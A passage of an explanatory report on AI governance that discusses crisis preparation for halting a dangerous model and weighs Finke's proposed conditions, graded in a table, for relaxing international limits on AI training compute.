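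Coordination at home and joint action abroad ranked near the top under most decision rules. But when the team counted only actions that could decisively alter the outcome, containing a deployed model ranked first. So a government could start on coordination before settling its attitude to risk, but coordination alone would not stop a dangerous model.

Mengesha and colleagues treat these results as tentative. They made the ratings themselves, with at most two for each case, and some ratings concern actions that no state has ever taken. Another team would have chosen different scenarios. The method also shows what a crisis would demand, but not whether any particular government has it. It deliberately sets no triggers, so the two governments could use it to learn what a halt requires but not when to call one.

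Some preparation requires few resources. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking its contacts with AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators. Chatham House recommends emergency powers with judicial limits, as well as regular exercises. Under the illustrative agreement, both countries could rehearse a halt every year at a working data centre, and would soon learn whether 72 hours was realistic. They would also need to update the scenarios. An American emergency-planning list from the 2000s was skewed towards terrorism because 12 of the 15 scenarios behind it concerned that threat.

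### The way back down

Negotiators have focused much less on ending limits than on imposing them. Finke reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties, including START and the Montreal Protocol, and found none with specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. Their exit terms mostly cover a state that wants to leave early.

Finke proposes four tests for a condition that would relax a limit on training compute. It should be accurate, meaning that it tracks whether the danger has really fallen even when companies try to satisfy it by other means. The parties should be able to verify it, it should leave them enough sovereignty to stay in the agreement willingly, and it should have worked in earlier treaties. Finke then grades seven options:

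| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
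| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Finke puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Rivals that disagree about the danger would probably care more about verification, because each would expect the other to declare success early.

The medium grade for an absence of incidents looks generous. Finke warns that calm under a limit doesn't show that development would be safe without it, and that someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose. A fixed time limit has a different weakness, because companies can prepare to expand as soon as it expires.

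Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties can't agree on them, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave after extraordinary events on four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct. The notice period would let signatories respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up.

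Leaving the conditions for lifting the limits until later makes an agreement easier to sign, and experience under the limits should help governments write them. But a government that expects to gain when the agreement ends has little reason to agree on conditions or an extension. Keeping the existing limits in force during a deadlock would be safer, though some governments would then refuse to sign. The illustrative agreement avoids part of this problem by setting its lifting conditions at the start, when neither side knows which company will trigger them.

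The conditions for lifting limits should be stricter than those for imposing them, partly because measurements are noisy. Suppose a limit begins when a score reaches 100, the true score is exactly 100, and readings have a standard deviation of five points. If the limit ended whenever a reading fell below 100, half of all readings would lift it, and companies would keep stopping and restarting. If it ended only below 90, about 2% of readings would lift it by mistake.

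However, a lower score on the same test isn't enough to justify lifting the limits. A model that can help make a weapon doesn't usually lose that ability, so the score may never fall. The growth measure has the opposite problem, since it should fall during the limits simply because they are working. The lifting conditions therefore need to be based on something that can improve while the limits are in force, such as safeguards. If the limits began because testers broke the safeguards within 100 hours, they might end only after a different team had tried for 300 hours and failed to break them.

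Even that would be weak evidence. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. An agreement should therefore lift limits in stages, with a new test after each one. Finke also envisages raising permitted compute gradually.

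A wide gap between the thresholds for imposing and lifting limits might prompt the leading country to start preparing to withdraw. After 90 days, the safeguards might survive 200 hours, which is too long to justify new limits but too short to lift the existing ones. The country would then have to give up more of its lead without any new evidence of danger. For results in that range, the agreement could partly loosen the limits, for example by allowing runs somewhat larger than the previous maximum while keeping the restriction on AI research.
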